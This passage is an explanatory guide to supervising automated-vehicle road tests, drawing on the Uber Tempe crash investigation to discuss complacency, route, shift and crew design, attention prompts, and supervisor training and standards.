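Automation complacency is a better explanation for the supervisor's inattention. She may have learned over dozens of uneventful laps that she could look away safely. Investigators could have tested this with footage from her earlier shifts, since complacency should grow with experience. If she was already watching television on her first solo shift, complacency would be a poor explanation. Eighteen other supervisors also had phone violations, so she was not unusual in breaking the rule. But people also use phones while driving ordinary cars, so the violations alone don't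 show that automation was to blame.

The earlier alert may also have mattered. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was disengaging. Vasquez took control, recorded the event and switched the system back on while the show was streaming. After several successful handovers like this one, a supervisor might start to assume that the vehicle will always give an alert when they need to take over.

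The system was also much less mature than the phrase "rare failures" suggests. Miller wrote in his email that takeovers happened once every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Vasquez took over less often on her drive. A lap took her about 23.5 minutes, so she had probably covered about nine miles since her last takeover. The system therefore needed help every few minutes or every lap, although most takeovers presumably prevented no crash. Koopman and Osyk expect supervisors to stay attentive when another failure is likely within minutes. Her case alone can't refute that, but a testing program shouldn't assume that frequent small problems will keep its supervisors watching the road.

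What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction at the time. Green reports that she later said she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages from Uber's managers on another phone. If so, she was still looking away from the road, but banning personal phones would not have been enough. Uber would also have had to stop messaging supervisors while they were on the road.

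### The dispute over cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

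Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but thinks it contradicts the agency's conclusion. He argues that if people predictably stop watching reliable automation, Vasquez's inattention resulted from how Uber had set up her job. Uber had far more time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash than someone with a few seconds to react. He believes investigators tend to blame the last human action before an accident, and cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which named a human as the cause.

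Green also calls complacency a circular explanation, since investigators infer it from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. This is only partly fair here, because investigators had 39 minutes of video showing the operator's inattention and didn't need to infer it from the collision. They did have to infer why she was inattentive, and there Green's objection holds. He also complains that the NTSB left the software out of its list of causes. That is true of the formal statement of probable cause, but the NTSB criticised both the software's limitations and the suppressed braking in its findings.

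The NTSB says that it does not assign blame. Vasquez broke a rule that she knew, and an employer could have predicted that some supervisors would break it. A court may care more about her violation, but someone running a test program has more use for knowing that such violations are predictable, because dismissing one supervisor leaves the next one alone in the same vehicle on the same loop. Green's argument is limited because the research he cites predicts slower and less reliable monitoring but doesn't show that every supervisor would stream television. Some of Uber's supervisors may well have followed the rules on identical routes.

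### The court case and what changed

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under her plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Green notes that Arizona did not hold Uber liable.

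The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require every company testing automated vehicles to submit a safety assessment, and that the regulators evaluate each one. By late 2019, only 16 companies had voluntarily submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they would deal with inattentive supervisors, and to have experts review it. At the time of the crash, Arizona did not require such a plan from companies testing with a person on board.

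Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and ended its Tempe operations in May 2018. When it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it had reversed most of the decisions described above:

| Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|
| One person per vehicle | Two, with the person in the passenger seat recording events and acting as a second monitor |
| Occasional checks of recorded video | A camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a manager when the supervisor looks away for several seconds |
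| Volvo's emergency braking off | Volvo's emergency braking on |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | No delay, and hard braking even if it can only reduce the impact |
| Up to 10 hours of driving, with a required break after at most 4.5 hours | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a required break after 2 |
| Top speed of 45 mph | Top speed of 25 mph |

Uber also changed the software to store an object's earlier positions and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber set up a separate safety department as well, which the NTSB thought might bring the greatest long-term benefit.

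Supervision remained repetitive under the new arrangement because Uber resumed testing on a loop only one mile long. At 25 mph, a lap takes less than two and a half minutes, so a supervisor could pass the same corners up to 100 times in a four-hour shift.

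## Designing test routes, shifts and crews

After the Tempe crash, Uber fixed problems with its crewing and braking but assigned its supervisors to a one-mile loop. The route, the shift and the crew all affect the same person, though a program may decide them separately. A dull route makes a two-hour stint harder, and a second crew member can't help much when a failure leaves less than two seconds to act.

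### Before the vehicle reaches a public road

Under the UK government's *Code of Practice*, updated in 2023, developers should test every software revision on the bench and in simulation, then on a closed track, and only then on public roads. They should keep a record of the evidence that convinced them a vehicle was ready. They also shouldn't rely on public trials to cover the full range of situations the system must handle.

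Repeating every track test for every small software revision would take a lot of time, so a manager has to choose which to repeat. One option is to run a fixed set of regression tests, which check that new software still does what the old version did, and add new tests for whatever the engineers changed. If supervisors then have to take over in a situation the fixed set covers, the program is releasing software too easily.

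The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE, recommends listing the system's known limitations before choosing a route (*AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight*, 2019). It also recommends that managers brief the crew at least once a day on that list, recent software changes, the route and the weather, and that the pre-trip checks start again after any change to the crew, vehicle or trip. SAE later included content from this guidance in *J3018* (2020), its recommended practice for supervised road tests.

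Comparing the list with the route takes little effort and can expose a serious mismatch. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the company's supervisors routinely met them on the Tempe loop. A manager who finds such a mismatch can change the route, hold the vehicle back until the engineers fix the software, or have supervisors drive that stretch manually.

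### Routes and speeds

Whether driving more slowly gives supervisors more time depends on the failure. It helps when a hazard comes into view at a fixed distance, for example after a bend. In Tempe, an attentive supervisor would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking after the curve at 44 mph, and about six seconds at 25 mph with the same brakes.

When the hazard has been visible all along and the vehicle fails to brake for it, a lower speed shortens the time budget, from 1.7 seconds at 40 mph to 1.1 seconds at 25 mph in the earlier example. The lower speed still helps, because a vehicle that never brakes hits with about 60% less energy.

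Engineers can give the supervisor more time to intervene by making the vehicle brake more gently, and therefore earlier. At 25 mph, reducing normal braking from 3 m/s² to 2 m/s² nearly doubles this time, to 2.0 seconds. But gentle braking is harder to notice, so it is also harder to notice when the vehicle fails to brake. After one second of braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle has slowed by only 4.5 mph, compared with 6.7 mph at 3 m/s².

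A manager can calculate how much time a supervisor would have to respond on each stretch of a proposed route and compare it with measured response times, such as the 2.4 seconds in Merat and Jamson's simulator experiment. Where supervisors would have less time than that, many would probably respond too late, so the program needs another safeguard there or a different road.

Repeating a route lets engineers compare two software versions at the same junctions, but supervisors watch familiar roads less closely. A program could keep one loop for comparisons, limit how often each supervisor drives it, and use other routes for the rest of the shift. Five loops, each driven in both directions, give ten options, so a supervisor who completes eight laps a shift need not repeat one that day. Someone should drive each new route manually first, because it may have hazards that nobody has listed.

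Varied routes probably help supervisors keep watching, but they don't make failures less rare, and experiments haven't yet established how much they improve detection in this job. A testing program can check whether a loop has become too familiar by comparing supervisors who know it well with newcomers to it who are equally far into a shift. If those who know the loop look away more, familiarity is a likelier cause than tiredness.

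### Backup braking and fault warnings

The vehicle's original emergency braking system can protect against failures that both the automated driving system and the supervisor miss, if it has its own sensors and software. Uber had switched off the original system in its Volvo.

The benefit of a backup brake depends on which failures the supervisor misses. A brake that reacts to objects in the road won't stop the vehicle from running a red light at a junction that appears empty. It may also miss the same dark clothing or unusual shapes that people miss. Braking for a false alarm can injure the crew or cause a rear-end collision, so engineers have to test the backup brake together with the automated driving system on a track.

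The backup brake also helps measure how often supervisors miss hazards. When it stops the vehicle for a real hazard and the supervisor hasn't reacted, the program may have recorded a miss without a crash. Managers should treat each such event about as seriously as a collision and scrutinize any proposal to disable the brake because it interrupts testing.

The supervisor's controls need the same care. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends that the emergency stop button and takeover functions meet ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems, even though the rest of a prototype can't. *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, a specification from the British standards body BSI, also covers evidence that overrides work, both in emergencies and when a supervisor takes over early as a precaution.

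When the system detects its own fault, it should warn the supervisor immediately. The UK government asks for an audible warning, possibly with a light or vibration as well. If the supervisor doesn't respond to a takeover request, the vehicle should reduce the risk as far as it can by slowing down, stopping or moving to a safe place. Uber's system in Tempe instead had a one-second delay with no warning.

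Supervisors may come to expect a warning whenever they need to take over, so the daily briefing should name the failures that the vehicle can't detect. If nearly all takeovers follow a warning, either failures without a warning are very rare or supervisors aren't noticing them, and the manager has to find out which.

### When to intervene

Waiting before a takeover gives engineers better data, but even a short wait makes late responses much more common. In an illustrative case, supervisors take an average of 1.0 second to brake once they have doubts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and their response times follow a bell curve. If they have 1.7 seconds to brake, about 4% of responses come too late. If the company tells them to give the vehicle another half second, 1.2 seconds remain and about 31% come too late, nearly eight times as many.

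Waiting also makes successful takeovers rougher. At 40 mph, a supervisor who brakes when the vehicle should have can stop with a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s². Stopping at the same point takes 4.5 m/s² if the supervisor brakes one second later, and 6 m/s² after a second and a half, which is hard on the crew and any driver behind.

Tesla reportedly asked some of its testers to let the software handle the whole drive and step in only to prevent a collision. They worked on the "critical intervention" team of a test group called Project Rodeo. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* describes the group based on interviews with nine current and former drivers and three engineers in California, Florida and Texas.

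More than one driver gave this account, but most of those interviewed were anonymous, so it doesn't prove there was a written policy. None of the nine had been in a crash related to the software, which is weak evidence that waiting is safe. Even if each driver had a 28% chance of such a crash during their time in the job, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them had one. Drivers who have crashed may also be less willing to talk to reporters.

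In published guidance, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants supervisors to learn to anticipate errors and take control before a situation becomes unsafe, and the UK government also expects them to anticipate the need to intervene.

Engineers can recover much of the lost data by simulating what would have happened after a disengagement, as Waymo does, or by rebuilding the scene on a track with a dummy. Both methods are less certain than letting the event play out, since a simulated cyclist may not behave like the real one. But if a team accepts simulation as evidence for releasing software, it can't easily argue that simulation is too weak to replace real near misses.

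A workable rule is for supervisors to take over at the first serious doubt whenever somebody could get hurt, and to wait only when the worst outcome is a delay, such as when the vehicle hesitates at an empty junction or chooses a slow lane. This rule produces many takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary, and managers have to accept them. If an engineer complains about each one, supervisors will start waiting regardless of the written rule. The vehicle's recordings will then show supervisors braking harder and with less time left when they take over.

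### How long one person should watch

Published limits on daily working hours mainly prevent exhaustion and sleepiness, while limits on continuous monitoring address the vigilance decrement. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium provides the figures for other transport jobs as reference points and acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test supervisors.

| Job | Limit |
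|---|---|
| Test supervisors, consortium baseline | A 15-minute break for every 2 hours of automated operation |
| Uber's supervisors after the Tempe crash | A break after 2 hours, and up to 4 hours in the driver's seat |
| US airline pilots | 8 or 9 hours of flight time, depending on when their duty starts |
| US air traffic controllers | 10 hours of work |
| US drivers carrying passengers | 10 hours of driving |
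| US drivers carrying cargo | 11 hours of driving |
| US train crews | 12 hours in 24 |

A two-hour stint is four to eight times as long as the 15 to 30 minutes in which most of the decline in vigilance occurs in the laboratory. The two-hour limit has very little experimental support, though the laboratory results don't prove that it is too long for professionals on city streets. Supervisors in the Chinese interviews typically stopped within an hour, and two hours makes more sense as an outer limit than as a target.

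The consortium would adjust its baseline for the complexity of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the supervisor has had. It notes that supervisors have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. A program should therefore shorten its stints as the system improves, though a manager who sees fewer successful takeovers may be tempted to lengthen them.

Shorter stints with more frequent breaks reduce monitoring time by only about a tenth. In an eight-hour shift, a supervisor who takes a 15-minute break after every two hours monitors for 7 hours and 15 minutes, while one who takes a 10-minute break after every 40 minutes monitors for 6 hours and 30 minutes. This calculation is only meant to compare the two break patterns. A program would be unwise to fill a whole shift with monitoring, and can use the rest of the time for manual driving, which also keeps the supervisor's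 skills fresh, or for work away from the road.

Fixed breaks don't suit everyone, because people tire at different rates. Favaro and colleagues recommend adding "smart breaks", which either the supervisor or the company can initiate. Supervisors rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale in a short survey, and should consider stopping if they score 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or more. They repeat the survey after the break. The company can also invite a supervisor to take a break after a camera or human observer detects fatigue, or after the supervisor does badly on a task during the drive.

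Supervisors will report fatigue only if doing so is safe for them. Favaro and colleagues advise against using the survey to judge performance, since people would then claim to be alert. They also suggest giving tired supervisors useful work off the road and keeping enough spare staff to replace them. If nobody ever takes a voluntary break or scores above 5, it is more likely that supervisors are afraid to report fatigue, or have no one to replace them, than that they never get tired.

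When start times have to change, Favaro and colleagues recommend moving them later, and gradually. To start four hours later, for example, a supervisor could shift by two hours on each of two days. A move to an earlier start should come after extended time off. They cite a study in which electronics workers slept better on forward rotations than on backward ones. Better sleep should help supervisors monitor automation, although the study didn't test this.

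Night work combines sleepiness with fatigue from the task, and Favaro and colleagues report that their effects add up. A cautious program would test by day first, then start night driving with shorter stints. Shorter stints at night have a precedent in US rules for pilots, which set the permitted flight time according to when duty starts.

Night miles can also account for a disproportionate share of the risk. In the earlier illustration, a program with half its miles at night has about 19 crashes per million miles, of which only 0.1 happen by day. Cutting its night driving by a tenth would prevent about 19 times as many crashes as ending its daytime testing.

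### One person or two

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board in early testing, so the supervisor can focus on safety while the other watches the system and takes notes. Each should know exactly who does what, but either may raise a concern. J3018 also recommends two people, so they can manage the workload and keep each other attentive, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. The UK government asks companies to consider having a second person who could take control.

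At Waymo, new supervisors start with a partner and may later qualify to work alone with certain software releases. Favaro and colleagues argue that a partner is not enough protection against fatigue, for reasons that came out of early investigations and discussions with supervisors:

- **Poor view.** The partner sits to the side, facing forward, and can't see the supervisor's face clearly. Other tasks may also keep the partner busy.
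- **Peer pressure.** Supervisors took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report someone they felt close to. They also tended to time their extra breaks to suit the other person.
- **Diffusion of responsibility.** Supervisors relied on the partner to notice their fatigue and assumed that all was well until the partner spoke up.
- **The partner's own fatigue.** Staying alert is hard for the partner too, especially if watching the supervisor is their only task.

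These reasons are plausible, but Favaro and colleagues give no figures for how often each problem arose. Waymo also saves money when one person is enough. More importantly, all four reasons concern how well a partner detects fatigue. A partner who can't see the supervisor's eyelids may still see a cyclist or notice that the vehicle is in the wrong lane. Favaro and colleagues still keep the partner as one layer of protection among several.

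The partner's main weakness in an emergency is that they usually have to speak. They must notice the failure, decide to speak and give the warning, and the supervisor must then understand it and act, all of which is unlikely to happen within 1.7 seconds. A spoken warning may work well for slower failures, such as a vehicle approaching a distant red light without slowing. A stop button for the partner would save time, but the crew would need to practise with it, because two people making different corrections could cause a crash.

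Diffusion of responsibility could easily cancel the benefit of adding a partner. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor alone misses 10% of dangerous failures, and a partner calls out in time to prevent a quarter of those misses. The crew then misses 7.5%. But if the supervisor relaxes because the partner is there, and their own miss rate rises above about 13%, the crew misses more than the supervisor would alone.

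A two-person crew still has clear advantages. The partner can take over note-taking, which otherwise draws the supervisor's eyes from the road, and a colleague in the next seat makes it much harder for the supervisor to watch a television show unnoticed. Neither advantage requires the partner to detect subtle signs of fatigue. To keep these advantages, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium bans both people from using personal devices while the system is driving.

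The common practice of removing the partner as testing matures is questionable. An early vehicle creates more work for the crew, but its frequent failures give the supervisor regular practice and reminders to watch. When failures are infrequent, there is less to record and more need for a second person to watch. A program could then keep the partner but switch their job from operating a laptop to watching the road. BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, the British guide for supervisors, offers little help with this because it excludes the role of the on-board test engineer from its scope.

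A crew arrangement is probably failing if partners almost never speak up, or if recordings show hazards that neither person mentioned. If partners always take breaks together at the same times, they may be adapting to each other instead of to how tired they are.

### Giving the supervisor something to do

Favaro and colleagues argue for giving supervisors extra tasks, citing research suggesting that people perform best with a moderate workload. In Waymo's framework, supervisors can comment aloud, label what they see or rate the driving whenever they choose. If they haven't done so for a while, an algorithm plays a spoken prompt, such as a question about current driving conditions. They may answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

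A supervisor gets a prompt after going a certain time or distance without interacting with the vehicle. Engineers can vary this interval so that experienced supervisors don't learn to predict the prompts. If a supervisor answers wrongly or too slowly, another prompt may follow. A second failure can lead to an alert, a call from support staff, a live video check or an invitation to take a break. If the answers suggest severe fatigue, the vehicle may need to pull over. Supervisors who have recently missed prompts may get them more often.

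Favaro and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such tasks improve alertness only briefly. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the brief readiness to respond that a signal produces from the steady alertness that a long task requires. This distinction may explain why the effect is short. Once the person has answered the prompt, the road is as monotonous as before. Waymo therefore repeats the prompts, more often when the drive is dull.

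Repeated messages may have a more lasting effect. Pi-Ruano and colleagues had 39 people drive on a monotonous simulated motorway while the car controlled its own speed. They had to take back full control if a road sign announced roadworks in their lane, and respond when the car ahead braked. When a voice also read out the signs, the drivers handled the messages better and stayed more vigilant throughout the drive.

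This is encouraging, but the conditions were quite different from those in a test vehicle. The participants still steered by hand, and the spoken messages gave them information they needed. A question asked only to check that someone is awake may work less well. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most research on measures like theirs concerns tasks other than monitoring advanced automation.

Prompts can also distract the supervisor. Suppose a prompt comes every five minutes and takes three seconds to answer, and the supervisor misses every failure that begins in that time. The supervisor is then unavailable 1% of the time. If they otherwise miss 10% of failures, the prompts help overall if they cut that to 9% or less. But a supervisor who misses only 0.1% without prompts would miss about 1.1% with them, or eleven times as many. So prompts suit a mature system with long quiet stretches,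 but an early system is better without them.

The trigger is also ambiguous, because a supervisor may have gone quiet either when nothing is happening or when a crowded junction needs all their attention. Favaro and colleagues insist that supervisors must be free to ignore any prompt, and suggest adjusting the frequency and difficulty of prompts to how busy supervisors are. A test program could go further and withhold prompts near crossings and roadworks.

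The content of the prompts probably matters as well. Many of the people who crashed in the Swedish test-track experiments had expected the car to act. If supervisors are asked what the vehicle should do at the next junction, they have to form an expectation, which they can check a few seconds later. Counting parked cars keeps them awake but draws their attention away from the vehicle's behavior. Spoken answers or wheel buttons are better than a tablet because they let supervisors keep looking ahead.

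Some programs' rules may have removed every source of stimulation for supervisors. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium limits conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle and restricts the radio, while Favaro and colleagues mention a change of music or a conversation as remedies for a tired supervisor. The two are compatible if supervisors save conversation for their breaks. On a quiet highway, though, requiring strict silence may do more harm than allowing soft music.

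A supervisor who answers prompts well might still miss a failure, because people can probably answer a familiar question as mindlessly as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. If late takeovers cluster just after prompts, the tasks are doing harm.

### A plan that tightens as failures become rarer

The following plan and all its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that each shift covers 100 miles and that failures fall from one per 100 miles to one per 5,000.

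| | One failure per shift | One per 10 shifts | One per 50 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Long sight lines, up to 25 mph | Busier roads, added one at a time, up to 35 mph | No new areas or higher speeds until the program has measured its miss rate |
| Laps of the same loop per shift | Up to 8 | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |
| Longest stint of monitoring | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Night driving | None | Stints of up to 30 minutes | Stints of up to 20 minutes |
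| Second person's main job | Recording events | Recording events and watching the road | Watching the road, with notes left until the vehicle has stopped |
| Prompts | None | After 10 quiet minutes | After 5 quiet minutes |

Some rules stay the same throughout. The backup brake is always on, the vehicle announces every fault it detects, supervisors take over at the first serious doubt, and nobody monitors for more than four hours a day. With 10-minute breaks, four hours of monitoring takes 4 hours and 30 minutes in one-hour stints and 5 hours and 10 minutes in half-hour stints. The half-hour stints add 40 minutes of paid time per person per shift.

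The manager moves to the next column when the estimated failure rate falls, and the estimate has to come from the whole fleet. At one failure per 5,000 miles, collecting ten failures takes about 500 shifts, which is two years for one supervisor but 25 days for 20 vehicles running one shift a day. The estimate should include failures that engineers find in recordings. Otherwise, if supervisors missed more failures, the system would seem to have improved. After a major software update, the old estimate may no longer hold, so the program should go back to the slower, simpler roads but keep the shorter stints.

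Constant measures can lower the crash rate in every stage, but tightening measures are needed to stop it from rising between stages. Without any of these measures, the illustrative program had 10 crashes per million miles in its early stage and 20 in its middle stage. A backup brake that prevents half of the crashes in both stages cuts the rates to 5 and 10, so the middle-stage rate is still twice the early-stage rate. To remove the rise, the tightening measures would have to halve the middle-stage miss rate, from 10% to 5%.

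No experiment has established that shorter stints, varied routes and prompts can keep supervisors vigilant. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* criticises a similar gap in SAE's practice, which seems to assume that trained supervisors make testing safe enough and includes little on how to measure whether they do. Until a program has measured the effect of its own plan, it can limit the danger by driving fewer public miles in the middle stage and doing more of its testing in simulation and on the track. Halving the public miles halves the expected number of crashes on public roads at any given level of vigilance.

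## Selecting and training supervisors

Under the plan above, supervisors take over at the first serious doubt, often with less than two seconds to act. They have to learn this before they work on public roads, because they will have very few chances to practise it there in a mature vehicle.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium divides the supervisor's job into anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle when they occur. Its 2019 guidance describes training in stages, with assessments between them. The table follows that order and adds supervisors' move to solo work at Waymo, which Favaro and colleagues describe.

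| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Checks of licence, driving record, criminal record and drug use, a short drive, and interviews about attitude | A clean record and basic driving skill |
| Manual driving | Classroom lessons, then braking, evasive manoeuvres and defensive driving on a closed course | A written exam and a driving test |
| Lessons on the system | What each sensor detects badly, how to switch the system on and off, and how to tell who is driving | Included in the next written test |
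| Closed-course takeovers | Scripted scenes in which the vehicle behaves as expected, then planted failures | A written test and a closed-course test |
| Supervised road work | Riding along or working as the second crew member, then supervising next to an experienced colleague | Experienced staff confirm the trainee's skill in increasingly complex traffic |
| Solo approval | Working with a partner, then taking on assignments that lead towards working alone | Approval for particular software releases |
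| Recertification | Closed-course practice, an exam on the current software, and supervised drives | Passing again, with remedial training after a lapse or a long absence |

Screening can exclude people with a poor record, but it probably can't identify who will stay vigilant. The consortium wants candidates who are interested in new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and who expect the vehicle to fail. An interviewer can ask about these attitudes, but they may change after a supervisor has watched the vehicle drive well for months. Uber's supervisor in Tempe had won an award for professionalism months before the crash.

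Training on the system also depends on what the engineers tell supervisors. One supervisor told Chu and colleagues that engineers may explain a new software version only roughly. A trainee can pass an exam on the system's known limits and be out of date after the next update, so a program has to test supervisors on the current version, as the consortium recommends.

### What the standards require

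The consortium's guidance and the British guide PAS 1884, which BSI published in November 2021, are both voluntary. California's rules are binding on companies that test there. The state approved the current version on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements.

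| | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | BSI, PAS 1884 | California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years of driving experience, no serious violation in the past three years, drug test, background check, interviews | Fitness to drive and prior experience | Licence held for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury, no conviction for driving under the influence in ten years |
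| Training on failures | Planted failures on a closed course, never on public roads | Expected and unexpected vehicle behaviour, hazards, handover points, and when to abort a test | Limits of the system, taught behind the wheel, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations |
| Assessment | Written and practical tests before public roads | Skills testing | The company certifies that the driver has completed its program |
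| Refreshers | Periodic, at an interval the company chooses | Refresher training | No requirement |

California's training requirements set no minimum hours or pass mark. A company must send the DMV an outline of its course, and a new one within ten business days of any material change. The duty to maintain a program and submit an outline dates from at least 2024, when it appeared in the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*.

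When a contractor employs the supervisors, the California DMV rules still make the manufacturer responsible for certifying that each driver is competent and has completed the manufacturer's own training program. At Waymo, for example, outside transport companies employ the supervisors and handle their training. A test manager who relies on a contractor's certificates should at least watch some of the assessments.

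The US industry standard is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. The 2020 revision was still current in 2026. It applies to Levels 3 to 5, whereas the consortium covers only Levels 4 and 5. Its scope excludes how companies should collect and keep data on their supervisors' performance, so a program can't use J3018 to tell whether its training has worked.

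The main changes in BSI's 2026 revision of PAS 1881, the companion specification for safe trials, cover route assessments, vehicle modifications, responses to incidents and near misses, and the design of override controls (ISHN, *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation*, 2025). PAS 1881 also requires supervisors to be able to intervene well enough for a company to count them as a safety measure. This gives companies a reason to collect evidence of supervisors' performance as well as attendance records.

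In July 2026, SAE International issued a personal qualification for supervisors, J3300/3, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), under which accredited examiners test their skills. It builds on J3300, a four-level certificate in basic skills such as cornering and braking. The U.S. Army's *Can you recover a car that is in a skid?* explains that the industry wanted J3300 because employers didn't always recognise each other's credentials. The new certificate may save a company from testing experienced recruits on the basics, but no general certificate can show that a recruit knows how that company's latest software fails.

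### Planting failures on a closed course

The consortium recommends that trainees first experience scripted scenes with known outcomes, so they learn what normal driving looks like. Instructors then introduce situations the system can't handle, and have trainees supervise a vehicle whose system is in a degraded state. The industry calls this fault injection. The consortium doesn't specify which failures to plant, how often to plant them, or what counts as a pass. The procedure below is one way to fill those gaps, and its numbers are illustrative.

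To keep an exercise with a planted failure safe, the instructor has a second brake pedal, and any pedestrian or vehicle that the test vehicle might hit is a soft dummy. Engineers confirm that the failure can't affect the trainee's brakes and steering, and that it ends as soon as the trainee takes over. Trainees also need to learn where to keep their hands, since a spinning steering wheel has injured one Waymo supervisor.

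**2. Starting with failures that leave more time.** To simulate a failure to brake, engineers hide the obstacle from the planning software, so the vehicle carries on at speed. A vehicle that normally brakes gently starts braking earlier, which gives the trainee more time to notice the failure and take over. An instructor can therefore start with a normal braking rate of 2 m/s², which leaves 3.2 seconds at 40 mph, and move to 3 m/s², which leaves 1.7 seconds.

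For unwanted steering, suppose the vehicle has 0.8 metres between its side and the lane marking. It begins to veer with a sideways acceleration *a*, and the trainee steers back with a sideways acceleration *c*. Then

time budget = √(2 × 0.8 ÷ (*a* × (1 + *a*/*c*)))

With *c* at 3 m/s², the trainee has 1.7 seconds if the vehicle veers at 0.5 m/s², 1.1 seconds at 1 m/s², and 0.7 seconds at 2 m/s². The 2 m/s² veer may be too fast for anyone whose hands are off the wheel, but it is still worth including because it shows trainees why hand position matters.

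Late yielding is harder to judge, because the vehicle may still respond. On some approaches to a dummy at a crossing, the vehicle brakes half a second late and stops safely at about 3.6 m/s² instead of the usual 3 m/s². On others it never brakes, and for the first half second the trainee cannot tell which will happen. A trainee who takes over passes in both cases, because waiting to find out would use almost a third of the 1.7-second budget.

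**3. The timing should be unpredictable.** If the vehicle fails exactly once in every ten approaches, a trainee who has seen nine normal ones knows that the next will fail. It is better to give each approach a separate one-in-ten chance of failure, so that the chance stays the same however long the trainee has waited. About one in eight sets of 20 approaches will then contain no failure, so trainees also learn that a quiet session can be normal.

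Trainees can predict the failure from other clues. The dummy should stand in the same places on normal approaches, and someone outside the vehicle should trigger the failures. The instructor needs to be ready to brake on every approach, so that trainees can't predict a failure by seeing the instructor's foot move towards the pedal.

**4. Training should include a failure that nobody has described to the trainee.** A trainee who catches only the failures taught in the lesson is mostly relying on memory. In the Swedish test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, seeing the car drift out of its lane didn't prepare people for its failure to avoid an object.

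Instructors should score the trainee's whole response to a failure. To pass, the trainee has to act within the time budget, choose a suitable action, keep control until the vehicle is safe, and know that they are now driving. The instructor should then ask the trainee what happened and compare the answer with the recording.

The pass mark has to allow for chance. If trainees must catch all 20 failures in a test, someone who misses 5% of failures on average passes only 36% of the time. If one miss is allowed, that person passes 74% of the time, while someone who misses 20% on average passes 7% of the time. If one approach in ten includes a failure, the test takes about 200 approaches. At one approach a minute, that is more than three hours, so the test is best spread over several sessions.

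Response times contain more information than a count of misses. Suppose one trainee takes 1.2 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and another takes 1.0 second with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the times follow a bell curve and the time limit is 1.7 seconds, the slower trainee is late for about 0.6% of failures and the faster one for about 8%. Ranking them by average speed would favor the trainee who is late more often.

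An unnecessary takeover shouldn't count against a trainee unless it was dangerous, such as a swerve without checking the next lane. But if a trainee brakes on nearly every approach, the instructor can't tell whether the trainee recognises failures at all. That trainee needs more time watching normal driving before repeating the test.

### What training can and can't improve

A supervisor needs the skill to take over, knowledge of how the system fails, and the ability to keep paying attention for months. A training session can improve one of these without improving the others.

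Handling practice is the most direct way to improve takeover skill. Reading about a manoeuvre is a poor substitute. For example, the simulator participants who couldn't override false emergency braking had only read how to do it. But about half of those who crashed in the Swedish experiments never began to steer, so better steering technique would hardly have helped them.

In those experiments, 31% of the 16 people who had only read a manual about the car's limits crashed, compared with 27% of the 60 who had classroom training. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the crash rate after classroom training could be anywhere from 30 percentage points lower to 21 points higher than after the manual alone. The two kinds of training were also tested in separate experiments, so people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. Still, more than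 a quarter of the people with classroom training crashed, so a better lecture seems unlikely to be enough.

The written warning about the rarity of hazards didn't help either in the road-clip experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues. Participants knew hazards were rare, but their responses still depended on how often hazards actually appeared.

Practice that lets supervisors see failures more often looks more promising. The one method that worked for Wolfe and colleagues was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and participants received feedback. It also raised false alarms, but these are often acceptable in road testing. The result supports brief, repeated practice with planted failures, possibly at the start of a shift. However, the task was visual search, and the improvement may fade within a shift once the supervisor has again seen only good driving.

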